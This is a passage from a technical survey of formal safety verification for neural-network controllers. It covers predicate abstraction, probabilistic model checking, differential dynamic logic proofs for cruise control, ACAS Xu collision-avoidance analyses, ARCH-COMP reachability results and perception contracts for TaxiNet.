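*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to bound the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. The tool computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group of states in the abstraction. This is an upper bound on the real risk because the abstraction allows everything the policy can do. Real unsafe paths give a lower bound, and refining the abstraction brings the two bounds closer together.

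False alarms become more complicated because the evidence against a policy is now a set of paths instead of one. Suppose the permitted risk is 15% and the tool finds two unsafe paths, each with a probability of 10%. If the paths share a start state, the risk from that state is at least 20% and the policy fails. If they have different start states, they show a risk of only 10% from each, and the tool has to add predicates that separate the two states. On 8 of the 32 test cases, the tool collected more than 10,000 paths at once, and 6of those runs reached the limit of 12 hours or 4 GB of memory.

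The test cases were versions of the same tasks in which chance can cause the failure, for instance by making blocks drop onto the table. The tool finished on 16 of the 32 cases, meaning it narrowed the risk to within 5 percentage points. In five more, it narrowed the range to below 30 points. For all four Transport cases, it showed only that the risk was between 10% and 100%.

In 10 of the 16 finished cases, the policy's worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 95%. The lowest upper bound for any policy was 19%, which took about two hours to establish for a four-block policy with 64 units per layer. Some of this risk may be unavoidable, since the blocks drop at random. The experiments show that the tool can measure how dangerous a policy is, but they don't yet include a policy safe enough to certify.

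The researchers also translated the networks into the input languages of five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Only one run finished within the limits. In that run, Storm took 180 seconds on a six-block policy, while the new tool took under 80 seconds on the same policy.

### Leaving the network outside the model checker

Storm performs much better when it doesn't have to process the network itself. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start at the initial state, run the network there, add every state that could come next, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a *Markov chain*, a list of states with the probability of each step between them. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a bad state.

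Their policies are stochastic. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the system picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a step in the chain is the probability that the network picks an action times the probability that the action causes that step, summed over all actions. For example, if the network picks "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and going up leads from A to B with probability 0.2, then going up contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of the step from A to B.

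The tests used three simplified games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road; in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles.

| Game | Neurons | States | Transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 64 | 496 | 2,000 | 11 s | 70% chance of getting across |
| Crazy Climber | 1,024 | 40,960 | 270,336 | 22 min | 100% chance of a collision |
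| Avoidance | 64 | 15,625 | 892,165 | 22 min | 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps |

The size and design of the network hardly matter, because the method runs the network without analyzing its weights. The policy must choose each action from the current state alone, but it can take images as input, as in two of the games. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states and transitions. Nearly all the time went into building the chain, at about 30 states a second for Crazy Climber, and Storm's model checking took negligible time.

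An earlier tool, COOL-MC, treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action, which can give misleading results. In Crazy Climber, this shortcut cuts the chain to 8,192 states and the time to under 2.5 minutes, but it gives a collision probability of 0. The probability is 1 when the model includes every action the policy might take, because a rare mistake becomes close to certain if the game goes on long enough.

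Because the policies gave some probability to so many actions, they could reach every state that the game allows. This removes the main advantage of fixing a policy, which is visiting only a small part of the state space. The reachable states are easier to enumerate when a policy always makes the same choice in the same state.

An explicit chain can also be used to study what happens inside a network in the states that satisfy a given safety property, as *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does by extending COOL-MC.

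The choice between the two approaches depends mostly on whether the network or the set of reachable states is larger. In the 2022 comparison, a simple enumerator verified the Racetrack policies in less than a second each and ran out of its 4 GB of memory on everything else. That comparison may slightly understate what enumeration can do. Recording whether each of 10¹⁰ states has been visited takes one bit per state, or 1.25 GB, so if the actual number of states for six blocks is close to the lower bound, a program that stored them more compactly might finish within 4 GB. The 10¹⁴ states of Transport would need at least 12.5 terabytes.

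### Larger problems and other networks

Since 2023, the tools have improved mainly by handling more kinds of question, not larger networks. The 2026 probabilistic experiments still use networks with two hidden layers of at most 64 units.

Putrich and colleagues give the most recent picture of how the basic method scales. Their 26 tasks include a logistics problem from the aircraft maker Airbus and trucks that can slip on icy roads, and the largest have at least 10⁴⁵ states. With 24 hours and 16 GB for each task, policy predicate abstraction reached a verdict on only 5 of the 26 neural policies and proved 4 of them safe. (The main subject of their paper is a replacement for the network that is easier to verify.)

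The verifier ran out of time on 21 policies, but the researchers found unsafe runs in 18 of them just by simulating the policy, so only three cases remain open. Given these results, it makes sense to simulate first and run the verifier only on policies for which simulation finds no unsafe runs. The results are also a sign that training doesn't reliably produce policies safe enough to be worth verifying.

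Another limitation is that an ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs. A policy for six blocks can't handle seven, so each new problem size needs a new network and a new proof. A graph neural network represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges, so the same network can work with any number of blocks. Vinzent and colleagues called support for graph neural networks a major step still to take.

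*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes GNNV, a verifier for graph neural networks that computes a set containing every output a network can give for a range of inputs. Its tests cover power grids and graph classification, where each run ends after one answer. GNNV could perhaps answer the single-decision questions that policy predicate abstraction needs. However, it does not yet handle changes to the graph's structure, and every move in Blocksworld changes that structure if "block A is on block B" is an edge.

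### What the discrete model leaves out

These proofs apply to a real robot only as far as the discrete model describes its environment accurately. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume such accuracy in most cases, and they add that discrete models tend to explode in size.

The objection is strongest when the discrete model is an invented grid standing in for continuous motion, and weaker when the model describes only what each action is supposed to achieve. In the latter case, the proof about the counter shows that x never reaches 5 if "advance" always adds exactly 1 and "wait" changes nothing. This is an assume-guarantee statement like those for the satellite, with a network in place of the rules. Control engineers could retune the controllers without invalidating the proof about the policy, as long as each action still has one of its modelled outcomes. But that condition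 remained an assumption, because none of the experiments described here established it.

The method can also handle variables that are real numbers. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a small wheeled robot whose state consists of such variables. Earlier work had checked whether the robot's network would ever drive it into a wall directly ahead, which is a single decision. The 2024 paper checked whether the robot would ever hit a wall several steps away. Real numbers allow infinitely many states, so the argument that refinement must eventually finish no longer applies. The model also still has to describe each movement by simple linear rules or fixed ranges.

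## Can a neural decision-maker be verified together with continuous motion?

Policy predicate abstraction needs simple rules of motion, which cars and aircraft rarely fit, because a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed and a turning aircraft follows a curve.

Researchers have tried two ways to verify a neural network's decisions together with continuous motion. The first analyzes the decisions and the motion separately. A proof about the motion gives a set of permitted actions for each state, and a solver checks that the network always picks one of them. The second treats the network and the motion as a single feedback loop and computes which states the system can reach. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing the two because the networks choose among a few discrete advisories while the aircraft move continuously.

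### A proof that leaves the choice open

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, keep the split. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving facts about programs that contain differential equations. A program in this logic can set a variable, choose freely among options, test a condition, or let physical quantities evolve for a while. If α is such a program, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of α. The safety of a cruise control becomes

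start → [(choose; move)*] gap > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times". The "move" part may stop at any moment up to the next decision, so the formula also covers the time between decisions.

In the paper's example, the car in front drives at a constant speed. Let d be the gap, c the closing speed, B the hardest possible braking and T the longest time between decisions. The invariant is

d > 0 and c² ≤ 2Bd

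since a car that brakes at B covers c²/(2B) of the gap before it stops closing. The "choose" part always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration a (positive if the car speeds up) as long as the gap stays open until the next decision and the car could still stop in time afterwards:

(c + aT)² < 2B(d − cT − aT²/2)

The paper's printed formulas mix two sign conventions for acceleration, and this version uses one throughout.

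The experiments set T to 0.1 and B to 100. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, full braking would use up 3.125 of the gap, so the car is still safe. If it coasts until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is too short to avoid a crash. Solving the inequality shows that the car has to brake at about 21.6 or harder. The paper gives no units, but if these are metres and seconds, the brakes are ten times as strong as gravity, so the example tests the method on an unrealistic car.

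### From permitted actions to a question about the network

A program called ModelPlex converts the "choose" part into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. A network verifier then looks for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action breaks the formula. If there is no such state, the network only takes actions that the proof about the motion allows.

Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a program that behaves identically, so that they can state the conclusion in the same logic as the original proof. They then prove that this program can replace "choose". The verification is split in the same way as for the hand-written cruise-control agent, except that a network replaces the agent and the formula replaces the predicate "safe".

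The result holds for unlimited time because every permitted action keeps the car inside the invariant. The verifier therefore only has to check the network's decisions one at a time, not sequences of them. The proof about the motion remains valid after the network is retrained, so only the network check has to run again.

Teuber and colleagues let users restrict the check to the range of values on which the network was trained, which for the cruise control meant gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200. The resulting theorem doesn't cover runs that leave this range, so it gives no guarantee for a car that falls more than 100 behind and later catches up.

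### Dealing with the squares

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, whereas the cruise-control formula contains squares and products. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second method, Mosaic, to bridge the difference:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces that lie slightly inside and slightly outside it.
2. It cuts the input space into tiles, lists the forbidden outputs for each tile, and passes the tiles to an existing verifier called nnenum.
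3. When nnenum reports a violation, Mosaic looks up which ReLU units are on and which are off at that point. With that pattern fixed, the network is a linear function, so an SMT solver can check the original curved condition exactly.

The last step removes spurious counterexamples without giving the whole network to the SMT solver. The solver's only unknowns are the network's inputs, and the cruise control has two. The tiling also reduces repetition. For one of the aircraft networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while listing every combination of conditions separately could produce 39 trillion.

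Teuber and colleagues tried six general-purpose solvers on the same problem with two cruise-control networks. Every attempt timed out after 12 hours, ran out of memory or returned "unknown".

### Cruise-control results

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLU units and one with four. Checking them took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the straight pieces followed the curves.

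The larger network failed. About 3% of its inputs led to forbidden actions, including some near the state in the worked example, with a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25. When a simulated car started in one of the regions the tool had reported, it crashed.

The tool reports every failing region, which shows where the network needs more practice. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside those regions. The new network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 combined with low relative speeds, and this check took 124 seconds at the usual setting. They suggest an emergency brake as a backup for the remaining region. Without a backup, the proof would no longer cover a car that drifted into that region.

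In another experiment, a network steered a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 test steps without crashing. Verification, which took 4.1 hours, then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training and testing had both drawn gusts at random, so the sequences of gusts that would cause a crash almost never came up.

However, a forbidden action does not always lead to a crash. The check can reject a safe network because it covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the network would never bring the machine to. A step-wise check would have rejected the counter policy that always stops at 3 for the same reason. This matters little for the cruise control, since the car may start in any state that satisfies the invariant.

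### Vertical collision avoidance

The most realistic test used networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units. There are nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory helps determine which network runs next. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

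Teuber and colleagues reused an earlier proof about the motion, in which Jeannin and colleagues used differential dynamic logic to establish which advisories are safe in which states. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

Two of the eight networks passed, the ones that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend", with proofs that took 21 and 17 minutes. The "do not climb" proof needed Mosaic's exact final step because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms. The other six networks failed. Finding the first counterexample took 2 to 83 minutes. Each failing network had between 5,259 and 49,428 failing regions, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and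 the network reverses this to a descent, which causes a near collision six seconds later.

The two successful proofs don't show that the system is safe. If the "do not climb" network orders a climb, a different network makes the next decision, and that network failed verification. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a less thorough search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues' proof did, so it would not detect a network that fails to raise an alarm when it should.

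### Following the loop instead

The other route is reachability analysis, which does not need an invariant or a set of permitted actions. A reachability tool starts with a set of states and computes a set that contains every action the network could choose in them, then one that contains every state the machine could be in at the next decision. It repeats this until the time limit. If none of the sets of states contains an unsafe one, the system is safe up to that time.

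Every set is an over-approximation, and the errors accumulate. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds a correction of −x/2 at each step. The true range halves every time, so after ten steps it is about ±0.001. A crude tool that tracks only ranges computes that x is within ±1 and the correction within ±0.5, but loses the fact that the correction always points towards zero. It therefore adds the two ranges and gets ±1.5 for the new x. After ten steps its range is about ±58.

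Modern tools avoid this mistake by keeping approximate formulas that link the action to the state. Curved motion and undecided ReLU units still leave some error, which grows because a larger set of possible states leaves more units undecided, and this makes the next set larger still. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into small boxes and follow each one separately.

Discrete decisions also multiply the cases a verification tool has to follow. If a set of possible states straddles the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", the tool has to follow both. With five possible advisories at each of ten decisions, there could be nearly 10 million sequences.

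*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists earlier work on both kinds of loop analysis, including a variant that trains a second network to imitate the motion. A network verifier can then analyse the whole loop as one network, but the result applies to the real machine only if the second network's error is also bounded.

### Why step-wise proofs had not settled ACAS Xu

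The proofs about single ACAS Xu decisions covered properties such as "if the intruder approaches from the left, advise a strong right turn". Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call these properties "only sanity checks". A sensible advisory can still come too late or be undone by the next one. VerSAILLE also checks one decision at a time, but it takes the property it checks from a proof about the motion, whereas people chose the ACAS Xu properties by intuition.

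Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, because parts of the real system were not public. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and HorizontalCAS has 40. Every network has five layers of 25 ReLU units. The VerticalCAS networks take up 103 kilobytes and replace a 1.22-gigabyte table. They gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time, so a safety proof for the table would not carry over to them.

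Their analysis uses network verifiers to find which advisories are possible in each small region of states, then works out which regions the aircraft can enter next. It allows for pilots who respond more or less strongly and for intruders that turn by up to one degree per second, and it can include pilot delay and sensor error. Both systems were safe within the assumed limits on how the aircraft move, but potentially unsafe once those limits were relaxed far enough.

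The proofs are narrow in other ways. The VerticalCAS proof assumed that the intruder flies level, and the HorizontalCAS proof fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Even with fixed speeds, the HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 CPU hours and divided the states into 74 million parts, according to Bak and Tran.

### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran analysed the early ACAS Xu networks themselves, across the full range of speeds. Each of the 45 networks has six layers of 50 ReLU units. Two ideas made this feasible. They rounded the state to a grid before giving it to a network, so that they could simply run the network on each grid point without analysing its weights. They also started from the collisions and worked backwards:

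1. They divided all near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were also changing relative altitude.
2. For each group and its advisory, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the grid points in that earlier set and kept only those where the network really gives that advisory.
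4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to have just begun.

If the search gets back to the start of an encounter, it has found a collision course for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

They had hoped to prove the system safe, but the search found collisions, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks also led to collisions. One case is worse than the slow-turn collision described earlier because there would have been no collision without the system. The aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into that path.

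Another collision ends a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction barely changes, but the network receives a very different input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random testing rarely finds such cases. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the altitude difference stayed at zero, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07.

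Bak and Tran proved that no collision course exists in the rounded system when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It has no time limit, because the search continued until there were no earlier states left. However, it checks for collisions only once a second, and it doesn't establish whether the networks are safe without rounding. At 964 feet per second, slightly below that range, the original networks can allow a collision.

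Bak and Tran suggest getting such systems certified by building the rounding into the real software, so that the proof applies to it. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table, and the method would work for any type of network because it only has to run the network. The system would still need few enough state variables to keep the grid manageable.

### Comparing the two routes

| Analysis | Networks | Encounters covered | Result | Time |
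|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 40, each 5 × 25 | One pair of speeds, variable turns | Safe within assumed limits | 227 CPU hours |
| Bak and Tran, all speeds | 45, each 6 × 50 | Straight-flying intruder | Unsafe | Usually under 1 minute |
| Bak and Tran, fast aircraft | The same, with rounding | Straight-flying intruder | Safe once a second | 32 minutes |
| Teuber and colleagues, vertical | 8, each 6 × 45 | Level intruder | 2 passed, 6 failed | 17 minutes to 5.5 hours each |

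The results are consistent with each other. Most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder, while the two aircraft in HorizontalCAS had nearly equal speeds. At those speeds, Bak and Tran proved their rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds. That is at most about two CPU hours on their 128 virtual processors, compared with 227 for Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis, which solves a harder problem because it allows for imprecise turns and a manoeuvring intruder.

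VerticalCAS passed a forward reachability analysis, while six of the eight networks that Teuber and colleagues checked failed a permitted-action check. The two analyses examined different networks and different sets of states. Forward reachability covers only the states that an encounter can reach. The permitted-action check also covers states that the networks might never produce, such as an aircraft six seconds from losing separation with a bad advisory already in force.

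Separate checking is the better choice when a proof about the motion already exists. It gives a result for unlimited time, and verifying the network again after retraining takes little extra work. On the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states that their own method had covered. Only one tool proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for a tenth of a second.

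The drawback is that someone has to find the invariant, which takes a line of algebra for a car following another car but took a research project for ACAS X. Reachability analysis requires only a model of the motion. It can also prove that a machine reaches its goal by a deadline, whereas a machine restricted to permitted actions may never reach it.

Neither route helps much if the networks are unsafe. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to more case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

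### When actions fail or the policy picks at random

A controller may choose correctly and still have its command fail. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the probability of an accident when such failures can occur. Its policies choose among a few discrete actions in a continuous world, and each action has a known chance of going wrong, for example by not executing or by executing twice.

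The method groups states into boxes, each defined by one range per variable. Within each box, it uses branch and bound to separate the parts where the network picks different actions. It then computes which boxes each action can lead to, both when the action works and when it fails. The result is a finite Markov decision process, which a probabilistic model checker can solve.

Suppose a cart is balancing a pole, and one box contains some states where the network pushes left and others where it pushes right. If the risk of the pole falling is at most 2% from the "left" part and 7% from the "right" part, the method gives 7% as the upper bound for the whole box, because the cart could be in either part. Splitting the box can lower this bound.

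With a stochastic policy, the probability of each action can vary a lot within a box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attach a range of probabilities to each transition. If the network pushes left with probability 0.6 to 0.8 across the box, and pushing left is the dangerous choice, the bound must be calculated using 0.8. Wide ranges make the bound useless, so the method uses sampling to find where the probabilities vary most and splits the boxes there. It also replaces boxes with shapes that can have slanted sides, which fit the reachable states more closely.

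Both methods cover a fixed number of steps and check for failure only at the end of each step. They also assume the motion is known and deterministic.

### Current limits

An annual friendly competition called ARCH-COMP gives the best picture of what reachability tools can do with a neural network in the loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. No network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons, and none has more than 12 inputs. These are some of the results:

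| Benchmark | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Not stated | 10 s | CORA proved it for a reduced starting set, in 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

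The competition's cruise-control proof begins with both cars' speeds known to within 0.2 metres per second and covers five seconds after the car in front slows down. VerSAILLE covers every speed in its range and a trip of any length. But the competition's model of the car is more realistic, because it includes air resistance and a delay before the acceleration changes.

Frequent decisions can make verification as difficult as large networks do. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions, each of which can add error. CORA succeeded only after its users shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set. On the quadrotor, a third tool, JuliaReach, needed starting ranges 100 times narrower in each of six variables. The docking problem has a fairly simple spacecraft and network,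 but its speed limit depends on the distance to the target, and no tool has been able to verify this curved condition.

The timing of decisions can change the verification result. The tool immrax treats the network as if it reacted continuously, and on one pendulum benchmark it found a violation. The other three tools proved the same network correct when it made a decision every 0.05 seconds.

Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and found only one more success than in 2024. The set of solved problems was essentially unchanged in 2026, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

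Most of these networks output forces or accelerations, so they are not decision layers. The exception is a version of VerticalCAS that uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units. Three tools settled each case they tried in under 0.4 seconds, but the starting heights spanned only 4 feet and the runs lasted ten decisions. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for switching between networks, so their developers wrote special code for this benchmark.

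None of the three tools considered every way the pilot might respond. They assumed either that the pilot always accelerates by the middle permitted amount or, in two of the tools, that the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the first assumption, the tools proved two of the four starting climb rates safe and found collisions for the other two. Under the second, only one was safe. Even that result doesn't prove safety for all pilots, because a different response could lead the network to give different advice later.

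## What if the planner's inputs come from a neural network?

Most of the proofs so far assume that the planner's inputs are correct. The cruise-control guarantee, for example, depends on the gap being long enough whenever the sensors report "safe" to the agent. With a radar, an engineer can turn this condition into a requirement on the instrument, such as "the measured gap is never more than half a metre too long", and add half a metre to the required gap to compensate. When a camera and a neural network supply the "safe" predicate, the condition becomes the weakest part of the argument, because nobody knows how to state it as a property of the network.

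### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

To check that a network reports every visible pedestrian, a network verifier would need a description of all the images that show one. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. Few such arrays form a meaningful image, and *CAMUS* (2019) points out that nobody can describe which ones do.

Defining a pedestrian as a head, a torso, arms and legs doesn't help, because somebody then has to define a leg in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that no specification of "classifies pedestrians correctly" can take a form that a network verifier could analyse. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes that engineers choose neural networks for such tasks partly because they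 work without an explicit specification, so more effort is unlikely to fix this.

One way around the problem is to let a program that generates images define a concept such as "pedestrian". *CAMUS* uses a simulator, and *Generate and Verify* uses a learned image generator. A verifier can then check whether the network gives the right answer for every image the program generates within some range of positions. The proof applies to real pedestrians only as far as the generated images resemble them.

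Another way is to state the requirement in terms of the world. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to define lane markings by the colours of pixels. It is easy, however, to require that the estimated distance from the centre of the lane be within, say, 20 centimetres of the true distance. The paper calls this kind of requirement a *perception contract*. Engineers can test it wherever they know the true distance, as in a simulation or on an instrumented track. A network verifier can't prove it, because the network's input contains only pixels, not the true distance. The contract therefore remains an assumption, and the research is about which assumption to make and how to tell whether it holds.

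### A contract for a traffic-light camera

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed treating the perception network as one more component with a contract. In their example, a car must stop within 3 seconds if the traffic light is red. They split this requirement in two:

- **Brakes and vehicle:** if the network's output is "red", the car stops within 3 seconds.
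- **Network:** if an image lies within a certain distance of a known picture of a red light, the output is "red".

A model checker can handle the first contract. For the second, one method groups training images that are close together and have the same label, and draws a ball around each group. A network verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same label everywhere in the ball. If that is too strict, the verifier can try to rule out only dangerous mistakes, such as calling a red light green, and allow those that may be tolerable, such as calling a green light yellow.

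The two contracts imply the requirement only if every image of a red light that the camera could take falls inside one of the balls, and nothing ensures this. Păsăreanu and colleagues accept that their evidence is conditional, and propose a run-time guard that switches the car to a fail-safe action when an image falls outside the balls. With photographs, the guard might trigger almost every time. The claim that every image inside a ball has the same true label is also only a hypothesis. Their detailed results come from an ACAS Xu aircraft network, where they proved 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong answers. That network has five inputs, so the results are little evidence about a camera network with 1.8 million.

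### The least that the rest of the system needs

Five years later, the same group reversed the procedure in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They computed what the rest of the system needs from the network instead of asking what they could prove about it.

One case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off its direction.

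The researchers divided the distance into three bands (left, centre, right) and the angle into three (pointing left, straight, right), and modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite system. With perfect estimates, the model is safe. They then removed the camera and the network, allowed the estimates to be anything at all, and computed an assumption as follows:

1. Mark the states in which the aircraft breaks a limit.
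2. Work backwards through every step that the estimates can't influence, and mark those states too. Every remaining route to a violation now ends in a bad estimate.
3. Merge the histories that an observer of the interface can't tell apart. If an estimate would be bad after any one of them, treat it as bad after all of them.
4. Forbid the bad estimates.

The remaining sequences of estimates form the *weakest assumption*, the one that rules out no more sequences than necessary. If the assumption can refer to both the true positions and the estimates, the system is safe exactly when perception satisfies it.

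Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning further right would break the angle limit, so the only safe command is "left". Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command: "right, pointing right", "right, straight" and "centre, pointing right". The network therefore has to output one of those three in this position, even though two of them are wrong, because the errors do no harm. Such requirements are easier to meet than perfect accuracy, and Boeing has been using them to help decide what to require of the network.

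The assumption can also serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates it. This version of the assumption refers only to estimates because the true position is unknown during operation. The monitor for the three-band model has 7 states and took 0.08 seconds to compute. With 101 distance bands, and therefore 303 possible outputs, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. TaxiNet's size doesn't affect the computation, which doesn't use the network's internals.

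The monitor can guarantee safety even when every estimate it receives could be wrong, because the model has no randomness. From a known starting point, the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the position. The 301 states match the number of combinations of position and angle that the aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft from its commands, without needing the camera's estimates to be correct. A real aircraft needs the camera because it drifts and skids, which makes dead reckoning too inaccurate. Adding drift to the model would make the monitor stricter, because it would have to forbid any estimate that is bad in even one of the possible positions. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety.

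### Measuring how often the network is wrong

How often the monitor would stop the aircraft depends on how often TaxiNet is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured this on 11,108 images from Boeing whose true positions they knew. The result is a *confusion matrix*, which counts how often each true value leads to each estimate. This is the one for the angle:

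| True angle | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet is correct 67.5% of the time and reports "left" 30.4% of the time. Overall, it picks the correct band for the angle in 70% of images and the correct band for the distance, out of five, in 62%.

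These probabilities replace the camera, the network and the weather in the model. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true position, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves. This makes the model a Markov chain, so PRISM can compute the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, the computation took less than 0.1 seconds. According to the published figures, an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight gets a command other than "go straight" 39% of the time.

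Using the same kind of model, PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks a limit. The drawback is that the monitor stops the aircraft whenever the network produces a forbidden estimate. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the chance of this is 26%, based on the published error rates. Over a long enough run, the chance of a stop approaches 100%, though it rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

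The researchers also tried a guard that needs less computation, a set of rules that detect patterns of network activity associated with large errors. When an image fails the check, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and on those accuracy rose to 76% for the angle and 66% for the distance, which lowered the computed risk.

The measured probabilities are estimates from a finite sample. The tool FACT can turn them into a confidence interval for the final risk, but it could not analyze more than 4 steps in two hours. The results also depend on two assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues state: the mix of images in operation never changes, and the test images are independent samples from that mix.

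### Wrong 1% of the time, over 50 decisions

Suppose a network supplies the predicate "the road is clear", a car uses it for 50 decisions per trip, and tests show that it is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a trip is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

To bring this down to 1%, the network could be wrong only about once in 5,000 decisions.

But errors needn't be independent. Low sun or a dirty lens can spoil every image on a trip. The same 1% error rate is compatible with very different risks:

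| How the errors fall | Trips with at least one error | Trips with five errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39.5% | About 5 in a billion |
| All together, on 1 trip in 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Never twice on the same trip | 50% | None |

Clustering makes the car safer than the independent calculation suggests if a single error is enough to cause a crash, but about two million times more dangerous if a crash takes five errors in a row. Many control systems are of the second kind, since they can recover from one bad reading. A confusion matrix contains only the 1% error rate, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

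The TaxiNet model assumes that errors are independent once the true position is known. In the published model, a guard makes the system give up after ten failed images in a row. If each image fails independently with probability 17.9%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes a failure, the next image will probably fail too, which makes a run of ten more likely.

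### Separate models for light and dark

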